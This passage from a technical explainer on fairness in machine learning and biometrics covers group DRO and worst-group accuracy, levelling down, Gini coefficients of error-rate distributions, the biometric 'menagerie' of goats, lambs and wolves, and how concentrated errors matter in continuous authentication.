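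minimise over θ: max over q of [q₁L₁(θ) + … + qₖLₖ(θ)]

An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group afresh at every step, which they found could make training unstable. Theirs shifts the weights gradually by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a training example and compute its loss ℓ. Call its group g.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small positive number that sets how fast the weights move.
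3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to q_g.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would be 0.02 and 0.98. In practice, the harder group's growing weight makes the network reduce its loss on that group.

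Diana and colleagues use the same exponential update, but refit the whole model in every round. They prove that, with K groups and losses between 0 and 1, ln K / (2ε²) rounds are enough for a random choice among the models from all rounds to come within ε of the best achievable worst-group loss. For four groups and an ε of 0.01, that is about 6,900 rounds. The proof assumes that each refit finds the best model for the current weights, which is possible for linear regression but not in general for neural networks.

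With ordinary settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, the same as standard training, and 66.4% on MultiNLI, compared with 65.7% for standard training. Sagawa and colleagues concluded that group DRO brought no improvement, although their figures show a rise from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds.

The cause was that large networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. Both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group. Once every group's loss is close to zero, including the largest, the group weights have almost no effect. The failures appeared only on new images, because the network had fitted the few blond men in the training set without learning to recognise others. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit for fairness, similarly notes that minimax methods produce solutions indistinguishable from those of standard training when standard training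 is already minimax optimal.

The remedy was regularisation, which restricts how closely a network can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues increased a penalty on large parameters from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The network could no longer get every training image right, so the training objective determined which images it got wrong. With standard training, accuracy suffered on the small groups, and worst-group accuracy on new Waterbirds images fell to 21.3%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO. On CelebA, standard training reached 37.8% and group DRO 86.7%. Stopping training early had a similar effect, and it also helped on MultiNLI, where the penalty had not.

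Small groups still lost more accuracy than large ones between training and test images. On Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

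Their final comparison, after tuning each method, also included upweighting, which samples every group equally often throughout training.

| Average / worst-group accuracy, 2019 | Standard training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

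Compared with standard training on Waterbirds, group DRO cut the worst-group error from 36.3% to 8.6% but raised the average error from 3.0% to 6.5%. That increase depends on the weights in the average, which follow the training set and give the two large groups 95% of the total. If all four groups counted equally, group DRO's average error would be at most 8.6%, since no group had a higher error. Standard training's would be at least about 9.1%, even if it made no errors on the other three groups.

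Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and the labels may not capture the attribute the model relies on. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues tested this by replacing gender with "wearing lipstick" and adding four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, lower than with the correct groups but still about twice the accuracy under standard training.

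### Rebalancing, retraining and newer methods

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that a simpler approach, discarding examples from large groups or giving them less weight, matched the best existing methods. Group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

Worst-group accuracy depends on which training examples are chosen within each group, as well as on the group proportions. *Mind the Tail* (2026) studies how to pick a small but useful subset of the training data. On Waterbirds, random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Random selection that matched the group proportions of the paper's own, better-balanced subset gave 63.7%. With those proportions fixed, choosing easy examples gave 64.0% and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%, so poor choices within the groups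 could cancel the whole benefit of better balance.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a network that relies on backgrounds has also learned to recognise birds. A network trained in the standard way had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds images. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94%. The networks could recognise the birds, but their final layer, which combines features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background.

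Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the rest of the network and retrained only the last layer, on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This method, deep feature reweighting, takes much less computation than group DRO and needs group labels only for the small set. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

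The broadest comparison, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), tested 20 methods on 12 datasets and trained over 10,000 models. When the methods had no group labels and balanced the classes instead, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% across the datasets for standard training, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for deep feature reweighting, the best result.

The gains depended on why the model did poorly on the group. Rebalancing the final layer added 8.1 points where the problem was a spurious correlation and 11.9 where one answer was much rarer than another. It added nothing where some kinds of people or images were scarce in the training data, and slightly reduced accuracy where they were missing. On MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with the scarcity problem, no method beat standard training's 68.6% by more than 0.1 points. NIST suggested under-representation in the training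 data as one explanation for false face matches. That looks more like scarcity than like the misleading backgrounds in Waterbirds, so success on Waterbirds is weak evidence that these methods would help with face recognition.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower worst-case precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are correct). For example, suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on both blond and non-blond men in the CelebA training set. It would correctly label 1,248 men as blond and wrongly label 6,687 as blond, so only 16% of the men it called blond would be blond. A worst-group accuracy of 90% does not reveal this, because accuracy is calculated separately for each group and doesn't reflect how many more non-blond men there are.

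Newer methods reach scores like group DRO's with much less information. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) adapts models pretrained on images and text so that they respond less to backgrounds. The adapted models' worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed above 90% even when every training image had the expected background, which the paper calls a new state of the art. Group DRO cannot give weight to a group with no training examples. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), removing the two small groups from the training data cut group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 27.6%.

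Group DRO's average accuracy in those tests was 94.8% with the small groups included. Its average accuracy was 1.3 points higher than in the 2019 result and its worst-group accuracy was 9.2 points lower, though the two experiments were not set up identically. Papers such as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) now report both average and worst-group accuracy and state which group labels each method used, so readers can see how much average accuracy a method gave up, and which labels it needed, to improve the worst group.

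### Levelling down

Much fairness research aims for a small gap between groups rather than a low worst-group error. In the table at the start of this section, the two groups' errors are 2% and 10% under system A, and both are 10% under system B. Moving from A to B closes the gap, but the worst-group error stays at 10% and nobody benefits. With 1,000 people in each group, 80 more people get a wrong result.

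Philosophers call this levelling down, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that common fairness methods encourage it. Their example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. The developers can change some of its least certain "low risk" predictions for black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when they can accept no more false alarms, they can close it by changing some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". This leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping black patients.

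This happens because a rule that two rates must be equal sets no standard for how good they must be. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to close a gap is often to help one group slightly and harm the other slightly. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and others, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in detection rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

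Strict egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake, can accept levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues quote one paper's claim that there is no obvious reason why some people should deserve a higher chance of error than others. They reply that a missed cancer harms the patient whatever happens to anyone else. They accept that levelling down can serve a further purpose, as when a county in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. They doubt that developers who equalise error rates usually have such a purpose, but they don't object to measuring gaps as a warning sign.

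Minimax methods avoid the problem if they also reject any model when another available model is better for one group and at least as good for all the rest. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, call this condition "no unnecessary harm". Systems A and B have the same worst-group error, so minimizing that error alone does not exclude B, but the added condition rules it out whenever A is available.

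Martinez and colleagues also proved that equalising the groups' losses cannot leave any group better off than under their minimax solution. If a model gives every group the same loss r, the smallest achievable maximum loss is at most r. The minimax solution achieves that maximum, so no group's loss under it exceeds r.

Equalising errors across groups can leave every group worse off than minimising the worst group's error. On the COMPAS data, Diana and colleagues' minimax model had an error of about 32.5% in its worst group and as little as 29.5% in others, while a method that equalised the errors gave every group an error between 38% and 39%. These results are on the training data, and the methods were not guaranteed to find the best model, so they show that equalising errors can raise them but not by how much it must.

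A minimax model can still be worse for some groups than a model trained the standard way, as the loss of average accuracy on Waterbirds shows. If the worst-off group gains from this, it is not levelling down, but the gain may be too small to justify the harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require each group to reach a set standard, such as a minimum share of cancers detected. For error rates, this amounts to the ceiling γ that Diana and colleagues use. Making one group's results worse helps to meet such a standard only if it improves another group's. Developers must still choose the standard, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that they should base the choice on the harm each kind of error does, not on mathematical convenience.

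## What does the Gini coefficient of an error distribution measure?

The Gini coefficient of an error distribution measures how unequally a system's errors fall on its users or groups. Economists use the same coefficient to measure how unequally a country's income is divided. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, towards 1, when one person has all of it. The Gini coefficient uses the error rate of every user or group, while the worst-group error uses only one rate and the largest gap and largest ratio use two.

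The coefficient is usually explained with a graph that Max Lorenz published in 1905, which shows what share of all income goes to the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini introduced his coefficient in a 1912 book. *The origins of the Gini index* (Ceriani and Verme, 2012) counts 13 formulations of it in that book. In 1914, Gini connected the coefficient to Lorenz's curve. Eberz applied the coefficient to the error rates of individual users of biometric systems. *SoK* (2025), a review of systems that recognise people by how they disturb Wi-Fi signals, does the same.

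### From error rates to a Lorenz curve

Suppose a system wrongly rejects five users 1%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 12% of the time, for a mean of 4%. The Lorenz curve plots the running total of the users' shares of the summed error rates, from the least affected user to the most affected.

| User | Error rate | Cumulative share of users | Cumulative share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 40% | 10% |
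| 3 | 2% | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 4% | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other and joining the points, starting from zero, gives a curve. If all five users had the same error rate, the curve would be a straight diagonal, called the line of equality. Here it falls well below the diagonal because the four least affected users receive only 40% of the errors.

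The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. The area under the diagonal is one half, so

Gini = 1 − 2 × (area under the Lorenz curve)

Each of the five strips under the curve is 0.2 wide, and their average heights are 0.025, 0.075, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.70. These add up to 1.25, so the area is 0.25 and the Gini coefficient is 0.5.

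The "share of errors" in the table assumes that everyone makes the same number of attempts. If they don't, the analyst must choose between error rates and error counts, which can differ on who is worse off. In the earlier example of the office door, the ten heavy users had an error rate of 1% and the ninety occasional users had one of 10%. The occasional users are therefore worse off by rate, and the Gini of the rates is 0.09. But each heavy user was rejected nine times and each occasional user once, so the heavy users are worse off by count, and the Gini of the counts is 0.40. Rates are better for judging how well the system recognises each person.

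### The same number from pairwise differences

An equivalent formula needs no graph. Let e₁ to eₙ be the error rates and ē their mean. Then

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2n²ē)

The double sum runs over every ordered pair, so it counts each difference twice. For the five users, the ten differences add up to 50 percentage points, which makes 100 when doubled. The denominator is 2 × 25 × 4 = 200, so the Gini is again 0.5. The Gini is half the average difference in error rate between two randomly drawn users, divided by the mean error rate.

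With few users or groups, this version cannot get close to 1. If one of n users has all the errors, it equals 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five users and 0.5 for two. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) therefore multiply it by n/(n − 1) in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, which makes the maximum 1 for any n. The corrected Gini for the earlier example of five users is 0.625. *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment* (2024) uses the same correction and notes that the final draft of an ISO/IEC standard on differences between demographic groups includes a Gini-based measure.

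The correction also reduces a statistical bias, though it does not remove it, and the remaining bias can be upward or downward. Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, showed that the uncorrected Gini tends to be too low in small populations when incomes follow any of three common distributions, and argued that the problem is much more general. The bias had often led economists to misread trends in industry concentration.

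When the formula is applied to groups, the result also depends on how the analyst defines them. In an example from Howard and colleagues, three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors have a corrected Gini of 0.25. Merging the first two leaves two groups with 10 errors each, which lowers the Gini to 0. An evaluator could exploit this to make a system look fair, so Howard and colleagues recommend reporting the groups and their sizes with any Gini. Using rates instead of counts does not solve the problem, because the formula gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. If the three groups had error rates of 5%, 5% and 10%, merging the first two would leave rates of 5% and 10% and raise the corrected Gini from 0.25 to 0.33, although nobody's error rate had changed.

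### What changes the Gini and what doesn't

Inequality researchers judge an index by how it responds to simple changes in the data. *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables* (Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky, 2025) sets out the usual requirements, and the uncorrected Gini meets four that matter for errors.

The Gini coefficient is scale invariant, so multiplying every error rate by the same number leaves it unchanged. Error rates of 0.01% and 0.05% have the same Gini as rates of 10% and 50%, which is 0.33. Eberz counts this as an advantage because it allows comparisons between systems with very different average errors. However, the Gini does not measure how many errors there are, and Eberz recommends always publishing it with the mean.

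The population principle requires that copying everyone leaves the index unchanged. Duplicating each of the five users, for example, gives ten users and still a Gini of 0.5. Eberz considers this property crucial because biometric datasets vary greatly in size and researchers rarely publish their raw data. The principle applies only to exact copies, so a small random sample of users still tends to give a lower Gini than the population it came from, as Deltas found for incomes. The n/(n − 1) correction reduces that bias but violates the principle, because duplicating the five users lowers their corrected Gini from 0.625 to 0.556. Measuring each person's error rate from only a few attempts biases the Gini upward, since chance makes users with equal error rates look unequal.

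Under the transfer principle, the index must fall when some of a quantity moves from someone with more to someone with less, without reversing their order. If one percentage point of error moves from the user with a 12% error rate to the user with a 4% rate, the Gini drops from 0.50 to 0.48. If it moves to one of the users with a 1% rate instead, the Gini drops to 0.44. The size of the drop depends on how many places apart the two users are in the ranking, not on the gap between their error rates.

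The transfer principle suits errors less naturally than money. *On the definition of a concentration function relevant to the ROC curve* (Gasparini and Sacchetto, 2020) describes the Lorenz curve as suited to characteristics that could in theory be transferred from one person to another. A government can tax one person and pay another the same amount. A developer who changes a threshold or retrains a model may reduce one user's errors and increase another's, but seldom by equal amounts, so the total often changes too.

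The remaining requirement is anonymity, which means that swapping two people's error rates makes no difference. A software update could move the 12% error rate from a young white man to an elderly black woman, and the Gini would stay at 0.5. The same value can result from errors scattered by chance across all kinds of people or from errors that fall entirely on one minority. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to look at who has the highest error rates. Health economists use a relative of the Gini, the concentration index, which sorts people by income or social status instead of by health, so its sign shows whether the rich or the poor have the advantage. Sorting users by age before adding up their errors would similarly show whether the errors fall mainly on the old or the young.

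A high Gini coefficient is not always bad. Eberz wants false accepts spread evenly, but argues that false rejects can be easier to handle when they are concentrated, because the operator can find out what is going wrong for a few users or offer them another way to log in.

### When a better system has a higher Gini

Suppose an update reduces two groups' error rates from 2% and 10% to 1% and 8%. Both groups benefit, and the gap between them narrows from 8 percentage points to 7. Yet the uncorrected Gini rises from 0.33 to 0.39:

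before: (10 − 2) / (2 × 12) = 0.33

after: (8 − 1) / (2 × 9) = 0.39

The error rate fell by half for the group that already had the lower rate, but by only a fifth for the other group, so the ratio between the two rates rose from 5 to 8. With two groups, the Gini depends only on this ratio, so it misleads in the same cases.

The Gini can also fall when the system gets worse. If a worse camera added four percentage points to each of the five users' error rates, they would be 5%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 16%. The differences between the rates would stay the same but the mean would double, so the Gini would halve to 0.25. A developer who aimed only for a low Gini could achieve it by making the system worse for everyone, a harsher form of the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise.

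### Errors or successes?

Error rates of 1% and 3% have a Gini of 0.25. The same two groups have success rates of 99% and 97%, and these have a Gini of 0.005. The gap is two percentage points either way, but for errors the formula divides it by a mean of 2% and for successes by a mean of 98%. Permanyer and colleagues give the general relation, which in terms of errors is

Gini of errors = Gini of successes × (mean success rate / mean error rate)

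Here the factor is 49. A system that is right nearly all the time will have a success Gini close to zero however its errors are distributed, so a report of "near-perfect equality" in accuracy gives almost no information about that distribution.

The choice can also reverse a comparison. In the update described above, the success rates rose from 98% and 90% to 99% and 92%. Their Gini fell from 0.021 to 0.018, but the Gini of the errors rose from 0.33 to 0.39. Health economists have argued about this for years, because many health measures can be stated as either an attainment or a shortfall, such as the share of children vaccinated or the share unvaccinated. Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, called the classical measures one-sided for this reason. Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall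 inequality*, found that relative measures, which divide by the mean as the Gini does, do not rank attainments and shortfalls consistently. The concentration index has the same fault. In an example from *When the technical is also normative*, it is 0.095 for people's health and −0.152 for the same people's ill health.

A simple remedy is to skip the division by the mean. The result, called the absolute Gini, is 0.5 percentage points for the two groups whether one uses errors or successes. It falls when everyone's error rate falls by the same percentage, so it partly reflects how many errors there are.

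Permanyer and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to divide the Gini by the highest value it could take at the same mean. Nobody can fail more than 100% of the time, so errors are most concentrated when some people always fail and the rest never do. If the mean error rate is ē, the Gini in that case is 1 − ē, and the normalised version is therefore

normalised Gini = Gini of errors / (1 − ē)

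Calculating the adjusted Gini from successes gives the same value, 0.255 for the two groups. When errors are rare, the adjusted Gini is close to the ordinary Gini of the errors, which is a good reason to calculate the Gini from errors. The adjustment matters for inaccurate systems. With a mean error rate of 40%, the ordinary Gini cannot exceed 0.6, so a value of 0.5 is close to the maximum.

Normalising involves a value judgement. It gives the same inequality score, 1, to a system that always fails 1% of its users and to one that always fails half of them. Permanyer and colleagues defend this because no further transfer could make either distribution more unequal. They borrow an analogy from the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which two judges who take bribes in all their cases are equally corrupt even if one hears fewer cases. The choice affected their comparison of countries' child survival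 rates from 1950 to 2015. The standard deviation fell throughout, but its normalised version stayed level until the end of the twentieth century.

### The other Gini coefficient

In classifier evaluation, "Gini coefficient" often means something else. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of true positives against the share of false positives at every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The other Gini is

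Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

The Gini coefficient used in credit scoring is 0 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, so a high value is good. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) notes that lenders frequently use it in place of the AUC to assess how well a credit score separates people who default from those who don't. Both measures are open to an objection by the statistician David Hand, recounted in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026), that comparing classifiers by AUC implicitly assumes different costs of error for each one.

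The names "Gini coefficient" and "Gini index" do not reliably distinguish the ROC measure from the inequality measure. *The Dinegentropy of Diagnostic Tests* (2020) uses "Gini coefficient" only for the ROC measure and "Gini index" for inequality, while *A Multiclass ROC Curve* (2025) uses "Gini index" for both.

The ROC Gini can be nearly perfect for every group even when the groups' error rates are very unequal. In the first section's example, groups A and B each have an AUC of 0.998 and an ROC Gini of 0.995, but their false non-match rates at the shared threshold (6.68% and 0.62%) have an error Gini of 0.42.

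Gasparini and Sacchetto explain that an ROC curve compares two distributions, whereas the inequality Gini describes only one. The Gini calculated from an ROC curve nevertheless equals the inequality Gini when the second distribution is a copy of the first with each value weighted by its own size. For the five users, this means drawing one user at random, then picking an error at random and taking the user who suffered it. The second user has the higher error rate 75% of the time, counting ties as half. That 75% is an AUC, and 2 × 0.75 − 1 gives 0.5, the Gini of the errors.

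### What other measures pick up

Eberz was wary of the standard deviation because the same value can come from a few extreme outliers or from many moderate ones. The Gini coefficient has the same weakness. Systems D and E below have the same mean error and the same Gini, but E is much worse for its worst-served users.

| | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 0% for half of users, 9% for half | 2% for nine-tenths, 27% for one-tenth |
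| Mean error rate | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Gini | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hoover index | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 4.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Kurtosis | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| 95th percentile | 9% | 27% |
| Atkinson index of success rates (ε = 2) | 0.0022 | 0.0078 |

The standard deviation squares each user's distance from the mean, so extreme users count for more. It is in percentage points and has the same value for errors and successes. Kurtosis, which uses fourth powers and then removes the effect of the overall spread, responds even more strongly to outliers, but it does not distinguish unusually low error rates from unusually high ones. If nine-tenths of users had an error rate of 5% and the rest had none, the kurtosis would also be 8.1, although nobody would be badly served. Eberz thought that the standard deviation and kurtosis together described error distributions well, but preferred the Gini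 coefficient because two numbers do not give a single ranking of systems.

A high percentile directly measures how high error rates are for badly served users. The 95th percentile is the error rate that 95% of users do not exceed. It is steadier than the maximum, which Eberz rejected partly because a larger dataset is more likely to include two very similar people. But it does not reflect how high error rates are above the cutoff. If a system always failed 2% of its users and never failed anyone else, the 95th percentile would be zero and the Gini coefficient would be 0.98.

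The Hoover index is the share of all errors that would have to move from one user to another to make everyone's rate equal. For the five users it is 0.40, because their error rates sum to 20 percentage points and the worst-served user is 8 points above the average. It is easier to explain than an area under a curve, but some changes in the distribution affect the Gini and not the Hoover index. For example, moving two percentage points from the 12% user to the 4% user reduces the Gini to 0.46 and leaves the Hoover index at 0.40.

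The Atkinson index has a setting, ε, that controls how much weight goes to the bottom of the distribution, so an analyst must state how much the worst off matter. The bottom of an income distribution contains the poor, but the bottom of an error-rate distribution contains the best-served users, and with ε at 1 or more, a single user with no errors pushes the index to its maximum. Analysts should therefore apply the index to success rates, as in the table, where it is about 3.5 times as high for system E as for system D. Its values are then tiny for any accurate system, and Permanyer and colleagues show that their normalisation cannot make the index for errors agree with the index for successes.

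## Do a few users account for most of the errors?

Indices such as the Gini coefficient summarise the error rates of individual users. In biometric tests that report these rates, a few people often account for most of the errors. In one of Eberz's eye-movement tests, two of about thirty people had all the false rejections. It is much less certain that the same people would do badly with different software or on a different day.

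### Error rates for individual users

A user's false non-match rate (FNMR) covers only that person's genuine attempts. Each user has two false match rates (FMRs), because a false match involves two people. One is how often strangers succeed when they try to pass as the user. The other is how often the user succeeds when trying to pass as somebody else.

When there are many users, analysts often report a high percentile of these error rates. Papers that measure accuracy report a low percentile, such as the 10th, because the users with the lowest accuracy have the highest error rates.

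One example outside biometrics is the Amazon reviews task in WILDS, a collection of machine learning benchmarks released in 2021 by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues. The model reads a review and predicts how many stars, from one to five, the reviewer gave. The test set contains 75 reviews from each of 1,334 people whose reviews were not in the training data, and the benchmark ranks models by their accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer. A model trained in the standard way was right about 72% of the time on average, but only about 54% of the time or less for one reviewer in ten. If the model had the same 72% chance of being right on every review, luck alone would put the 10th percentile at about 65%, so most of the gap reflects real differences between reviewers.

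Computing a percentile requires no demographic labels, only a record of who wrote each review. But the percentile doesn't show what the badly served reviewers have in common.

An average FMR can hide one very successful attacker. If 99 people can each pass as a random user 1% of the time and one person can do so 50% of the time, the average is still about 1.5%. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* therefore proposes a worst-case standard. A system is δ-secure if everyone's chance of being accepted as a randomly chosen user is below δ. For an enrolled user, the randomly chosen user may be themselves, so in a system with n users, anyone the system always recognises has an acceptance rate of at least 1/n. A system with 100 such users therefore cannot meet a standard of 1%, even if it never accepts an impostor.

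### Sheep, goats, lambs and wolves

Speech researchers had long called people whom their systems handled well "sheep" and people whom they handled badly "goats". *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves* (Doddington, Liggett and colleagues, 1998) gave testable definitions. Sheep are the majority, for whom the system works normally. Goats are hard to recognise and have a disproportionate share of the false non-matches. Lambs are easy to impersonate, so the system is unusually likely to accept a random stranger's voice as theirs. Wolves are unusually likely to be accepted as other people, even without trying, since the impostor trials compared one person's ordinary speech with another person's voice model.

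The data came from NIST's 1998 evaluation of speaker recognition, which included 12 systems and 500 speakers recorded over the telephone. Different handsets can make the same voice sound different, so Doddington and colleagues used only women's recordings from one type of microphone. This left 535 genuine trials from 154 women. The official evaluation had compared each recording with only ten voice models, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory reran its own system on every pairing of recording and model to get more impostor trials, for a total of 399,462.

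For each animal, Doddington and colleagues tested the hypothesis that no speakers of that type exist. If there are no goats, for instance, genuine scores should have the same distribution for every speaker. They compared speakers' average scores using an analysis of variance and then rank-based tests, which do not assume that scores follow a normal distribution. The rank test for goats covered the 39 women with at least five test recordings, and the one for lambs and wolves covered 219 women. They rejected the hypothesis at the 1% significance level in every test. More lamb-like women also tended slightly to be more wolf-like (a correlation of about 0.26), but neither tendency was related to being a goat.

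Doddington and colleagues also found that the most goat-like quarter of speakers accounted for 75% of the false non-matches at a threshold where the FMR was 10% and the FNMR was 1%. This is much weaker evidence than the statistical tests. One per cent of 535 trials is about five errors, and the researchers ranked the speakers using the same scores that produced those errors, so a speaker who got a few low scores by chance would have looked like a goat.

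Doddington and colleagues thought it more likely that speakers vary continuously than that they fall into the distinct types the animal names suggest. They also warned that some of the differences might come from something associated with the speaker, such as their phone. *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie* tested a set of face images and also found statistical evidence of goats, lambs and wolves.

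Yager and Dunstone later defined four more animals using two averages for each user. One is the average score when the system compares the user's samples with each other, and the other is the average score when it compares them with other people's. Users in the top or bottom quarter on both averages belong to one of these types:

| | Low scores against others | High scores against others |
|---|---|---|
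| High scores against themselves | Dove | Chameleon |
| Low scores against themselves | Phantom | Worm |

Chameleons and phantoms are individual users with displaced scores, like the groups in the first section. With a shared threshold, strangers can easily pass as chameleons, and phantoms are often locked out. A personal threshold could help both, but it would do much less for worms, whose genuine and impostor scores lie close together. If the two averages were unrelated, each type would contain about one user in sixteen, so a much more common type needs an explanation. The categories are relative, so even a worm may never experience an error in a very accurate system.

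### Are the goats the same people every time?

An operator can help goats, the users a system often fails to recognize, only if the same people remain goats. Teli, Beveridge and colleagues (2011) asked in *Biometric zoos* whether a person who is a goat for one algorithm on one data set is also a goat for another algorithm on another data set. Evidence from irises and fingerprints suggests that the answer is often no.

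Paone and Flynn (2011), in *On the consistency of the biometric menagerie for irises and iris matchers*, ran three algorithms on the same iris images. A third of the people were "weak", or troublesome, users for only one of the three. About a quarter had one weak eye and one that was not. Paone and Flynn concluded that an operator can reliably label weak users only by sticking to one algorithm and treating each eye separately. In 12 iris tests reported in *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012), who counted as a wolf, lamb, sheep or goat changed with the size of the code computed from each image, the method of computing it and the safety model. The paper argues that membership in these groups is often a matter of degree.

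The largest study of persistence, *The Myth of Goats* (Hicklin, Watson and Ulery, 2005), concerns fingerprints. US agencies had reported that about 2% of people have fingers too worn to match. *The Myth of Goats* traced this belief partly to a confusion between poor prints and people whose prints are always poor. A print can be poor because the finger was badly placed on the scanner, and the same finger may give a good print the next day. The one earlier study with repeated prints found two people out of 100 whose ridges had worn away, but most of its subjects were manual labourers, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0% to 4.7%.

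Hicklin and colleagues used ten sets of prints of both index fingers from each of 6,000 people who had entered the United States at least ten times in six months. They ran two accurate matching programs on every pair of prints from the same finger, and called a comparison hard if at least 1% of comparisons between different people would score as high. Between 0.5% and 0.8% of comparisons were hard. Nobody had fingers that were always hard to match, fewer than 0.05% of people (three of the 6,000) had fingers that were hard to match in most comparisons, and fewer than 0.3% had fingers that were hard to match in even a quarter of them.

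The last criterion is easier to meet than it sounds. Ten prints make 45 pairs, and one print too poor to match any other would make nine of them fail, or 20%. Two such prints would make 17 pairs fail, or 38%, which is enough to meet the criterion. Hardly anyone met it. The failures came mostly from particular prints rather than particular people.

This result may not hold for people with more worn fingers. Frequent travellers are mainly flight crews and business people, and Hicklin and colleagues warned that other populations, scanners or less accurate programs would probably give different results. The iris studies also don't show that errors are random within one system. A company normally uses one algorithm with fixed settings, so its system can fail to recognise the same employees every day even if a rival product would recognise them. A second algorithm may help those employees more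 than a better camera would.

### Why concentration matters more when checks repeat

Most of the systems discussed so far check a person once, at a door or a login screen. Continuous authentication keeps checking during use, for example from the way someone types, swipes or moves their eyes, so it can detect a stranger who sits down at an unlocked computer. In such a system, an average FMR of 10% can hide attackers who are never caught, as the first section explained. Eberz distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which recur for the same attacker and victim.

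The difference is easy to calculate. Let f be the FMR for one pair of attacker and victim, and suppose that for a given pair each check is independent of the last. The attacker survives n checks with probability fⁿ. Over N pairs, the share of attackers still undetected is

(f₁ⁿ + f₂ⁿ + … + f_Nⁿ) / N

After one check, the share of attackers still undetected is the average FMR. If that average is 10%, the share after three checks can be anywhere from 0.1% (if every pair has an FMR of 10%) to 10% (if a tenth of pairs have an FMR of 100% and the rest have zero). After two checks, the share is the square of the average FMR plus the variance of the pairs' FMRs, so the mean and standard deviation are enough to calculate it. In practice, a person's posture and mood change slowly, so consecutive checks are not fully independent and attackers are harder to catch than the formula predicts.

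When a system checks users repeatedly, false rejections are a bigger nuisance if they are spread evenly. Eberz's eye tracker produced about four samples a second, and combining more than 100 of them per decision brought little further improvement. A system that decided once every 100 samples would make 1,152 decisions in an eight-hour day. With an FNMR of 1% for everybody, it would interrupt each employee 11 or 12 times a day. If it instead always rejected the same 1% of employees and never anyone else, the other 99% could work undisturbed.

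### What Eberz found in 16 datasets

*Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (Eberz and three co-authors, 2017) is the main study of these patterns. It combines the survey of 25 systems described in the first section with measurements on 16 datasets. Chapter 4 of Eberz's thesis covers the same work.

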